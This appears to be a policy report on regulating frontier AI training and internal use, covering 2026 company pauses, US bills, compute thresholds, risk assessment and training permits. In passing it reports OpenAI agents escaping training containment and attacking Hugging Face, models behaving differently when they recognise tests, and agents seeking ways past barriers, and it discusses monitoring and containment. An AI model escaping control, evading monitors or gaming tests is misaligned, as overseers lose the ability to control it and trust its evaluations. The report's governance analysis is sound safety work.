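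Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the company wanted to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions). Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others will follow. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that the company has found over 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

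These pauses make a legal hold point look less drastic, because two leading developers have now stopped important work for weeks at a time. But each company decided for itself when to stop and what would justify starting again. OpenAI also released another version soon after holding one back. *AI #197*, by the blogger thezvi, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model by early December.

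### The federal government's voluntary measures

The Trump administration has mostly asked developers to cooperate voluntarily. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 asked them to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials finished the testing framework by early August but kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. Because access is tied to a release, the arrangement does little about models that developers keep internal.

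The government has also used compulsion. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) mentions a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order. Officials can therefore stop a model in some circumstances even without a licensing law. But developers cannot prepare for a standard they have not seen. De Mooy suggests making the thresholds for AI public while keeping the government's methods of assessment secret, as has long been done in export rules for encryption and computer hardware.

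On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is not legally enforceable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed the accord but warned that even one company abandoning its voluntary commitments could put the public at risk, according to InfoCom.

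The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two federal security agencies issued more detailed advice on 16 October. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises their ten voluntary practices. The agencies advise developers to carry out a structured risk assessment before training runs and evaluations as well as deployments, and to begin only when their leadership is satisfied. They also advise developers to hold drills and use independent external auditors.

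The practices define a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without instructions and that compromises the limits set by its operator. A "near-miss" is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an agent that made an unauthorised payment would cause a control incident, but if an outsider had tricked it into paying, the event would normally be classified differently because somebody had instructed the agent. Shared definitions like these would let companies compare incidents, which biological laboratories still struggle to do.

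A developer that ignores the practices breaks no law. The American biosafety manual is also advisory, but grant terms make it binding on many laboratories. The government could likewise make the AI practices binding on some developers by writing them into its contracts.

### Proposals for binding rules

Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress in October. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, the draft develops a framework the company published in June. The framework covers only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The draft would require them to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department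 would regularly review each developer. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill.

The power to stop a model would be much narrower. The government could block a model's release or use only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

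Baker Botts observes that no disclosed incident has caused harm on that scale. The test concerns future risk, so the power could still be useful. But after the outage at OpenAI on 4 July, officials would have had little evidence of a billion-dollar risk, although a serious attack followed within days. By contrast, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the Peach Bottom plant because its operators were sleeping on duty, and didn't have to predict an accident with a minimum death toll.

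Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a broader framework on 7 October. Under it, NIST would write enforceable standards for developing and deploying AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists loss of control and agents that escape from secure testing environments among the risks these standards must address. A covered model would need an independent audit before release, but the audit would come too late to prevent an accident during training, so the development standards would have to address that risk.

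Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. The pause would work as a hold point for the whole industry, which Congress or an agency could lift only by writing those rules. The permanent ban is closer to the 2026 gain-of-function policy, which denies federal money to prohibited experiments regardless of their safeguards.

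*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy document from November, draws most directly on the older regimes. It proposes that NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies develop a common scale of AI hazards, with safeguards for each level, and publish it within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would be modelled on biosafety levels and the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories.

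The Department of Energy sorts its own nuclear facilities into three categories, largely by how much radioactive material is present. An accident at a category 1 facility could have significant consequences outside the site. An accident at a category 2 facility could affect much of the site, and one at a category 3 facility only the immediate area. A similar scale for AI might classify agents by whether they could damage only their test environment, the developer's whole network or outside organisations as well. In July OpenAI's agents went from disrupting the company's own systems to attacking another company within days, so a level set before training could quickly become outdated.

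The November document also proposes independent examiners inside AI companies, modelled on supervision of large banks and nuclear plants. Another example it cites is a Pentagon agency that stations staff in contractors' factories to watch weapons being made.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published in September, called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on risk prevention could keep up. Its sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes five principles for legislation. Developers would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies. A waiting period would limit how soon a new model could help build its successors. The government could block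 training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

| Feature | Anthropic's draft bill | Cantwell's framework | Sanders–Casar bill | November framework | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Very large models from companies with high AI revenue or research spending | Systems that could cause catastrophic harm | Advanced AI development; superintelligence | Hazard level of the model | Training or internal use of a new frontier model |
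| Prior permission | No routine approval; a court can block release or use | Independent audit before release | Pause until federal rules exist; superintelligence banned | Would depend on the rules for each level | Company assesses risk first; government can block |
| Graded safeguards | Company writes its own safety plan | Safeguards in proportion to risk | Left to the later rules | Set by government for each level | Must improve as capabilities pass thresholds |
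| Inspection | Regular review by registered evaluators | Continuous outside testing | Left to the later rules | Examiners inside the company | Mandatory tests and embedded evaluators |
| Change control | Regular reviews may catch changes | Continuous testing may catch changes | Left to the later rules | Examiners could follow changes | New assessment for each new frontier model |
| Incident reporting | Major incidents to the Department of Commerce | Reporting of serious failures | Left to the later rules | Penalties for hiding known risks | Public disclosure of serious incidents |

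Change control is the least developed part of the AI proposals. Amodei would require a new assessment for "a new frontier model", but a developer can retrain a model every day without giving it a new name. None of the proposals has anything as specific as the eight written tests a reactor owner uses to decide whether a change needs approval.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports the self-assessments but doubts that a law could specify a report that a determined company could not game. He argues that the risk reports developers already publish have been revealing, but only when the company respected their purpose.

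### State laws and Anthropic's change of position

California has also passed laws on auditing AI developers. Baker Botts notes that Anthropic's draft bill borrows language from the state's recent AI laws but would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. A single federal system would spare companies repeated audits of the same model, but if its rules were weaker than the state's, the public could be less protected.

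Unlike the draft, Amodei's outline would make federal law a minimum and leave states free to adopt stricter rules in most areas. Companies would also remain liable for harm caused by their negligence, even if they had followed the new rules. The government could block training or internal use that presents an "unacceptable risk to the public", a much lower threshold than the draft's billion dollars or 50 casualties.

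Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research organisation LawAI, agrees with many of these proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He wrote on social media that the October draft was the only federal bill the company had supported, and that it contained none of the essay's main ideas. Common Dreams reproduces his suggestion that somebody write the strong bill Amodei describes, and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports it. That seems a fair test, because a company can change its mind in a month, but lobbying for a specific text takes more commitment than publishing an essay.

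### The waiting period

AI developers already use models to write code and prepare data for later models. In the extreme form of this practice, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, each model would build the next without human involvement or understanding. Amodei thinks models may soon be capable of this and that no company should allow it. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which developers could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could extend the period.

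Suppose, for example, that better in-house models double the speed of research every four months. With a 90-day wait before using each new model, researchers would be about three months behind the newest one and would work at about 60 percent of the speed they could otherwise reach (2^(−90/122)). With a 14-day wait, they would work at about 92 percent. Slower research would also delay the next improvement, but these figures do not include that effect.

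Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a more detailed model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. In its median result, a 60 to 90 day wait starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland calls both figures highly uncertain. They are also based on a wait that applies to every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer that made many small upgrades might avoid much of the delay.

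Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait voluntarily. Lifland estimates that if the company kept doing so throughout the period of rapid progress, the two milestones would be delayed by about two and four weeks, respectively. He expects the six-week postponement of pre-training to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues during it. The postponement could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to protect the weights before there is a new model to steal.

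Chemical law has a waiting period of similar length. New chemicals require 90 days' notice, during which the Environmental Protection Agency assesses their risk. An AI waiting period would work more like this one if evaluators had to report on the model before the wait ended.

### Embedded evaluators

In his September essay, Amodei asked companies to let independent evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this. According to Punto Informatico, six researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, have had such access to new Claude models since mid-October. OpenAI followed Anthropic's commitment by announcing that it would allow some form of embedded evaluation.

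The idea resembles the NRC's resident inspectors, but those inspectors enter a plant by legal right and work for an agency that can order it to shut down, whereas the METR researchers depend on Anthropic's cooperation. thezvi argues that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Nuclear inspectors also see confidential designs, so secrecy alone is a weak reason to exclude evaluators rather than choose a few and bind them to confidentiality.

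Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators would have a legal right of access to every frontier developer. They would judge whether each developer's safety practices are adequate and whether it follows them. The government could block a model only by following a defined procedure, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this division of powers, although he expects disputes because nobody can yet measure the risks reliably.

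### Competition with China

President Trump opposes binding limits on AI. InfoCom reports that he has warned that strict rules could slow American progress, and that he argues for lighter ones because China could catch up. He cancelled the signing of an earlier version of the June executive order because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News.

An American rule would delay American developers without directly delaying Chinese ones. The delay would matter more if the American lead were small. Two months would be a sixth of a one-year lead but all of a two-month lead.

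Amodei accepts part of this argument. He rejects a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he thinks the United States can lengthen its lead and use some of the extra time for safety. He would block shipments of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and stop people there from using foreign data centres remotely. He also wants stronger action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model.

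Some limits on training would even help the United States compete. Rob Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that it is entirely possible the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies. If so, faster training at a poorly secured company also speeds up its Chinese rivals. Requiring companies to secure their weights before training a stronger model would slow them down but protect more of their lead.

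The administration has applied a different standard to biology, where it stopped funding dangerous gain-of-function research even though foreign laboratories could continue it. The virologist Angela Rasmussen has complained that her field faces stricter rules than AI companies do. Her case is strong for federally funded laboratories, but a private laboratory without federal money escapes most of those rules, so the contrast is partly between public and private research. The administration could also reply that limits on AI would give up more economic benefit, because a more capable model may bring a country a great deal and a more dangerous virus brings little, but that difference does not make an accident with such a model less harmful.

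### The argument that slowing down is too little

Lifland thinks Amodei's plan would not give developers enough time to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. In his view, they need many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing the race.

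Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objects that Amodei's waiting periods would let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. Sanders compares AI development to a car heading for a cliff and wants the driver to brake, not just ease off the accelerator.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, also of the AI Futures Project, criticise prior approval itself, arguing that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become. Case-by-case regulation might then give companies official approval to continue dangerous work, Common Dreams reports. Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, a limit that does not require judging each model.

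Nuclear history gives their criticism some support, since the NRC's first major risk study greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. But the agency kept licensing reactors because it could also rely on engineering tests, inspections and physical barriers. An AI regulator with less evidence would have to refuse more applications or accept more risk. A cap on computing power would avoid that choice, but it would slow harmless research and safety work unless the law exempted them.

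### The votes in Congress

None of these proposals had become federal law by early December 2026. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation on AI has largely stalled but that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January. Any bill the current Congress does not pass will lapse, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs. The same applies to two other bills De Mooy describes. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits and security testing of frontier systems, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Department of Commerce tell congressional leaders about serious incidents.

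Wiblin expects Democrats to have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that normally end a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a vote. Wiblin thinks this is possible for an AI bill, since several Republican senators favour action. To override a presidential veto, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives, because an override takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if every member votes.

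A general licence for training is unlikely to attract many Republicans soon. Wiblin sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports to Congress. Lawmakers could also attach provisions to bills that Congress has to pass anyway. One measure he considers popular in both parties would require companies to secure their model weights before they train more powerful models.

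## Deciding in advance which training runs are hazardous

A rule that requires permission or precautions before training needs a trigger that a developer can check before starting. The older regimes use a list of organisms, a quantity of a chemical or the expected result of an experiment. Some AI proposals would use the identity of the operator instead.

### A list of known hazards

Regulators can list Marburg virus because it already exists, but they can't list a new model's weights before the training run has produced them. They could list published models with known dangers, but that would only cover developers who start from one of those models.

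Ball and Ramakrishnan see problems with two other kinds of list. A list of dangerous algorithms would be hard for officials to write in advance, and it might show foreign adversaries which secrets to steal. A list of dangerous properties, such as a strong tendency to deceive people, would require agreement on which properties matter and how to measure them. It would also discourage developers from investigating their own models, because finding a listed property would bring them under the law.

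A list of training activities looks more practical. It might include reinforcement learning in which a model practises breaking into computers, training that gives an agent access to the internet, and training on data about dangerous pathogens. Developers know beforehand whether a run includes any of these, because their staff choose the data and design the tasks. Executive Order 14110 similarly set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

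But a model can also acquire dangerous abilities that nobody meant to teach it, so although a list is a good trigger for known types of dangerous training, it is a poor one for general pre-training.

### What training computation measures

More computation lets a developer train a larger model on more data, which usually makes the model better at many tasks. To measure this relationship, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score. They then assumed that:

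*capability = k × ln(training operations) + b*

Here *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms and data, and *k* measures how much extra computation helps. The average *k* across three families of Llama models was 0.168, so ten times as much computation adds about 0.39 points (0.168 × ln 10). For comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.56 points higher than GPT-4.5.

Computation is therefore a reasonable guide to the general ability of models built with similar methods. It becomes less reliable over several years because developers find better algorithms and data, which raise *b*, and a compute threshold does not account for *b*.

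### Falling computation needs

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ operations today, and the requirement falls threefold each year. After three years it will be:

*10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴*

A 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023 found that the computation needed to reach a given capability fell about threefold a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. At the tenfold rate, a capability that requires 10²⁶ operations today would require 10²³ in three years. A developer could then reach it without crossing either the usual American threshold or the European one.

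Other estimates range even more widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found a rate of about 1.6× per year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found 16× or 60×, depending on how it combined the data.

| Source of the rate | Yearly fall | Operations needed after three years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
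|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.9 years |
| 2024 study | 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 10²³ | 1 year |
| MIRI, highest estimate | 60-fold | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

These estimates differ in what they measure. Gundlach holds the data and the size of the model fixed, which leaves out much of the gain from better data. MIRI measures how little computation later developers need to match a capability that somebody has already reached. Those developers may be able to train a small model on a larger one's outputs. An early example of this method, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities and needed 3 percent of the computation. The last row is also an extreme case, since MIRI expected a rate of about 20 for the following year.

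The evidence behind all the rates is weak. Developers often keep their training computation secret, and models soon master the tests that researchers use to compare them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) adds that much of the measured progress may come from larger computing budgets, because a few important inventions save more computation in larger training runs. If so, the computation needed for a fixed capability may fall more slowly than the usual figures imply. But the study extrapolated from experiments at least 100,000 times smaller than the runs it drew conclusions about.

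*The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that thresholds must come down as training becomes more efficient. It warns that rules based on computation would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

France and Germany, by contrast, wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ operations within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to changing the threshold.

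Both sides have a point because a threshold can serve two purposes. The computation used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). A threshold of 10²⁶ meant to cover only the largest runs would therefore have to rise to about 1.25 × 10²⁸ in three years. One meant to cover a fixed capability would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²⁴ over the same period, even at the threefold rate. These differ by a factor of about 3,400, so lawmakers need to decide which purpose the threshold should serve. The Seveso thresholds avoid this problem because the toxicity of a tonne of chlorine has not changed since 1982.

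Proposals for international agreements also differ on the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four that would ban training above a specified number of operations, and their thresholds range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷.

### Reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use

A short period of reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on the Chinese company Xiaomi's models, describes a run that cost $2.6 million and raised the larger model's score on a programming test from 58.4 to 72.6. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, that money buys about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or about a fifth of the European threshold and 2 percent of the usual American one.

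Reinforcement learning is also taking up more computation. DeepSeek used 3.75 percent as much computation for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning as for its pre-training, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning computation more than tenfold between o1 and o3. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of computation to use for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 to 28 percent as total computation grew.

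A threshold for total training computation will cover more of this work as the work grows, but it counts every operation equally. An operation spent teaching an agent to use tools may add more danger than one spent on predicting text. One proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for post-training. The MiMo run would have used nearly 20 times that many, at the price assumed above.

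A training threshold does not count the computation a model uses when it is run. A model can give better answers if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and programming, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

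*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests adding the logarithms of training computation and computation per answer, each with its own weight. If the weights were equal, a model trained with a hundredth of the computation could make up the difference by using 100 times as much for each answer. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) uses the same hundredfold reduction in training computation as an illustration, but gives no evidence for the exact figure.

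A measure that combined training computation with computation used after training would be more accurate but harder to apply in advance. A developer can plan its training computation but may not know how much computation people will later use on each task. Rules on internal use are a better place to count this later computation, because the developer decides how much computing power to give its own agents.

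### Counting the operations

Developers and regulators also disagree about which computation to count. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has recommended leaving out repeated calculations and abandoned branches of development. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) objects that developers could then hide much of their work from regulators. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed runs and computation used to generate artificial training data.

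The answers can change the total considerably. In the larger MiMo model's reinforcement learning, 43.8 percent of the cost went to the model's attempts at tasks, 43.5 percent to adjusting the weights and 12.7 percent to grading the attempts. A developer that counted only the weight adjustments would report less than half of the computation. A law could require developers to add up the computation from every stage and branch, much as the Seveso addition rule combines different chemicals.

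The authorities also have few ways to check the total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own figures. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues in response that few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie about it, at the risk of eventual discovery. That is convincing for a huge secret run, but less so for a company that can stay just below a threshold by counting its compute in a debatable way.

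Despite these faults, compute is a practical basis for a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training, and nobody has found an equally convenient measure that tracks danger better. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what matters and what regulators can measure. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using compute thresholds to select models for closer examination.

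European law already allows the Commission to consider other facts, including a model's size, its autonomy, its test results and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). But test results and user numbers come too late to help anyone decide whether to allow a training run.

Computation therefore works well as a first screen, provided that regulators revise the threshold regularly and count post-training separately. But it doesn't measure danger, because a run above the threshold may be harmless and one far below it may produce an agent that can attack other companies.

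### Predicting what a run will produce

Under the 2026 biology policy, researchers assess whether an experiment could produce any of seven dangerous outcomes. Under an equivalent rule for AI, developers would assess whether a training run could produce, for instance, a model that can break into secure computer systems without help.

Developers can predict general performance fairly well. Ho and colleagues tested their method by using only data from before September 2024 to forecast the following year. They deliberately chose a difficult date, just before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The forecast did not account for these models, yet it was only slightly too low as a result, which is encouraging.

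Longer-range forecasts are much less precise. Ho and colleagues projected that by October 2028 leading models would be able to do tasks that take a person 17 weeks, with a 95 percent interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. A regulator might reasonably treat a model that can do 2.6-week tasks very differently from one that can do 30-week tasks.

Predictions also improve once training has begun. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* fitted a curve to the share of problems that a model solved early in reinforcement learning. The curve closely matched the model's final performance, even in very large runs. A developer could use such a curve to decide whether to continue a run, but would have to start it first.

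Both studies predicted scores on ordinary tests, and a model's general ability only partly predicts any particular skill. On tests with more than 25 results, the single capability score explained 71 percent of the variation on average. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did better on a programming test than its general score predicted. A developer could therefore correctly forecast its next model's general ability and still misjudge how well the model can attack computers.

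Developers can remain quite unsure whether a model has dangerous abilities even after training it, as Anthropic was with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI was with Astra. If the two companies could not rule out such abilities by testing the finished models, they could hardly have done so before training them.

Tests can more easily prove that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. The result depends on the instructions, tools and computation that the testers provide, so a better-equipped user may find an ability that the testers missed. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

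The expected result is still a useful trigger when the developer is deliberately seeking a dangerous ability. If a company rewards a model for finding unknown weaknesses in software, it can't plausibly claim to be surprised when the model learns to find them. But for general-purpose training, predictions are too uncertain to be the only basis for deciding whether a run may begin. A rule that relied on them would also favour developers who were optimistic about the risks.

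### Why nuclear-style probabilities are hard to produce

Instead of relying on these judgments, a regulator might set a numerical limit on risk and require permission for any run that exceeds it. Reactor safety goals state acceptable risk as a number, and some researchers want an equivalent for AI. One proposal in the literature that Hatz reviews would require developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below limits set in advance.

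Nuclear engineers calculate such risks from records of equipment failures, and AI has no comparable record. To show with 95 percent confidence that a type of accident happens less than once in 10,000 years of operation, an operator needs about 30,000 years without one. All American reactors together have accumulated only about 5,000 reactor-years. A developer that runs 10,000 agents at once would collect 30,000 agent-years in three years, but it would probably replace the model several times in that time. The agents would also be copies of one another, so they would provide much less evidence than 10,000 separate machines.

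Researchers also lack an agreed list of the ways an AI system could cause a catastrophe. An engineer drawing an event tree for a reactor knows that every path to core damage leads to overheated fuel. Loss of control over an AI system has no single physical end point, and experts disagree about which routes to it are realistic. Kierans and colleagues, who support the nuclear comparison, concede that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes can seem less clear than those of nuclear accidents.

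The failures are not independent either. A single cause can defeat several barriers, as when contaminated fuel disables two emergency generators. Agents with the same weights share the same flaws, and a model that monitors them may share those flaws too if the developer trained it in a similar way. Unlike contaminated fuel, an agent may also search for a way past each barrier.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto and colleagues, nevertheless sets out a method for tracing the possible paths from a model's abilities to harm. Assessors place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands and record their evidence and assumptions. Writing these down makes the reasoning easier to criticise, but the bands rest largely on their judgment where no record of failures exists. Lipsitch and Fouchier's estimates of the risk of influenza research differed by a factor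 of millions, even though they could draw on decades of laboratory experience.

Other engineering methods assess hazards without producing a final number. Kierans and colleagues describe earlier work that applied hazard analysis from aviation and medical devices to machine learning. The analysis revealed real hazards but needed continuous monitoring after deployment to remain useful. Kierans and colleagues recommend safety cases that examine particular scenarios, as nuclear operators do.

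At present, estimated probabilities are more useful for comparing safeguards than for deciding which runs need permission. If an estimate shows that most of the risk comes from one network connection, the developer should close it, even if the estimate of total risk is wrong by a factor of 100. But if the law set a limit of one in a million, whether a run met it would depend mostly on which experts the developer had hired. AI regulators could begin without numerical goals, as the American nuclear regulators did.

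### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these problems by regulating the company rather than the model. The sample law in their proposal, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Because planned spending counts, the law could cover a well-funded newcomer before its first large training run.

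Once a company is covered, the law can address all its risky activities, including how it guards secret algorithms and checks for disloyal employees. It can also address dangers from combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a company with a highly capable agent that lacks information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has it. Each might pose little danger alone, but the agent could use the weaker model's information.

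The law also wouldn't have to define what counts as a new model. A company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found, and separately before any major decision likely to increase them, whether it called that decision a new model, an update or a new training method.

One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that this would be easy to notice.

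They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to smaller companies, and admit that they have no very good solution for developers behind the frontier. The MiMo run shows that reinforcement learning that costs a few million dollars can substantially improve an existing model, and a small company could start with weights that somebody else has published.

*What counts as an AI startup*, from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues that revenue measures a company's size better than computation or training cost. It says developers now combine so many existing parts that the total cost of training is nearly impossible to measure. Revenue is easier to check, but a company has none until it has customers. A laboratory could raise billions of dollars from investors and use a dangerous model internally for years without selling anything.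 Research spending is therefore the better trigger for rules on training and internal use.

But spending identifies only the company. A developer with a budget of $1 billion may run thousands of experiments, most of them small and harmless, and a regulator could not review each one in advance. Of the four triggers, company status is the best for requiring registration, regular reports and inspection, but a rule requiring prior permission also needs a way to select particular runs. The Federal Select Agent Program similarly registers a laboratory as a whole and separately approves a few restricted experiments. A covered AI developer could report all its major training plans but need approval only for runs that exceed a compute threshold or involve a listed activity, such as training an agent to attack computer systems.

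## Containing, inspecting and stopping a model during training and internal use

A permit for a selected training run could borrow steps from several older regimes. Suppose a developer has finished pre-training a model and plans ten weeks of reinforcement learning on 50,000 chips, during which agents will practise writing software and finding security flaws in it. That is a listed activity, so the run needs permission. The developer also wants to use the model for its own AI research after the run. The permit has six parts: a safety case, hold points, a second permission for in-house use, a test for later changes, incident reports and stop orders.

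### A safety case before training

The closest precedent for the first step is the preliminary safety analysis report that a company submits before it builds a reactor. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to AI, arguing that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

The document might cover the same subjects as OpenAI's September guidelines, which focus on alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The hypothetical developer would have to show that its scoring doesn't reward agents for cheating, that the training environment can contain an agent that tries to escape, and that somebody would notice an escape in time to act.

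The developer could support the claim about monitoring by replaying an earlier incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI did this with the July attack on Hugging Face. In the replay, OpenAI's new monitoring raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is useful evidence, but the test was easier than a real incident because OpenAI had expanded the system after learning about the attack.

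Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers review the safety case and each can veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. These checks are sensible, but every reviewer works for the company, and a permit would add a reviewer from outside it.

The safety case format suits AI, but the evidence available to support a case is less adequate. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors. They are also difficult to apply before training, when there is no finished system to examine. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them in terms of deployment.

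The developer would therefore have to rely mainly on showing that its barriers would hold even if the model became very good at breaking into computers and tried to do so. Reactor designers reason similarly when they add a containment building instead of assuming that the fuel will never melt.

### Hold points during the run

The permit lets training begin but sets hold points, perhaps every two weeks and whenever the model reaches an agreed level of capability. At each one, the developer saves the model, tests it and waits for permission to continue. The NRC similarly lets a company build a reactor but requires the company to get separate permission before loading fuel.

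OpenAI has tried something similar voluntarily. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale. Like a chemical company's pilot plant, small runs provide some evidence before the riskier step, though they can't reveal everything about a large run.

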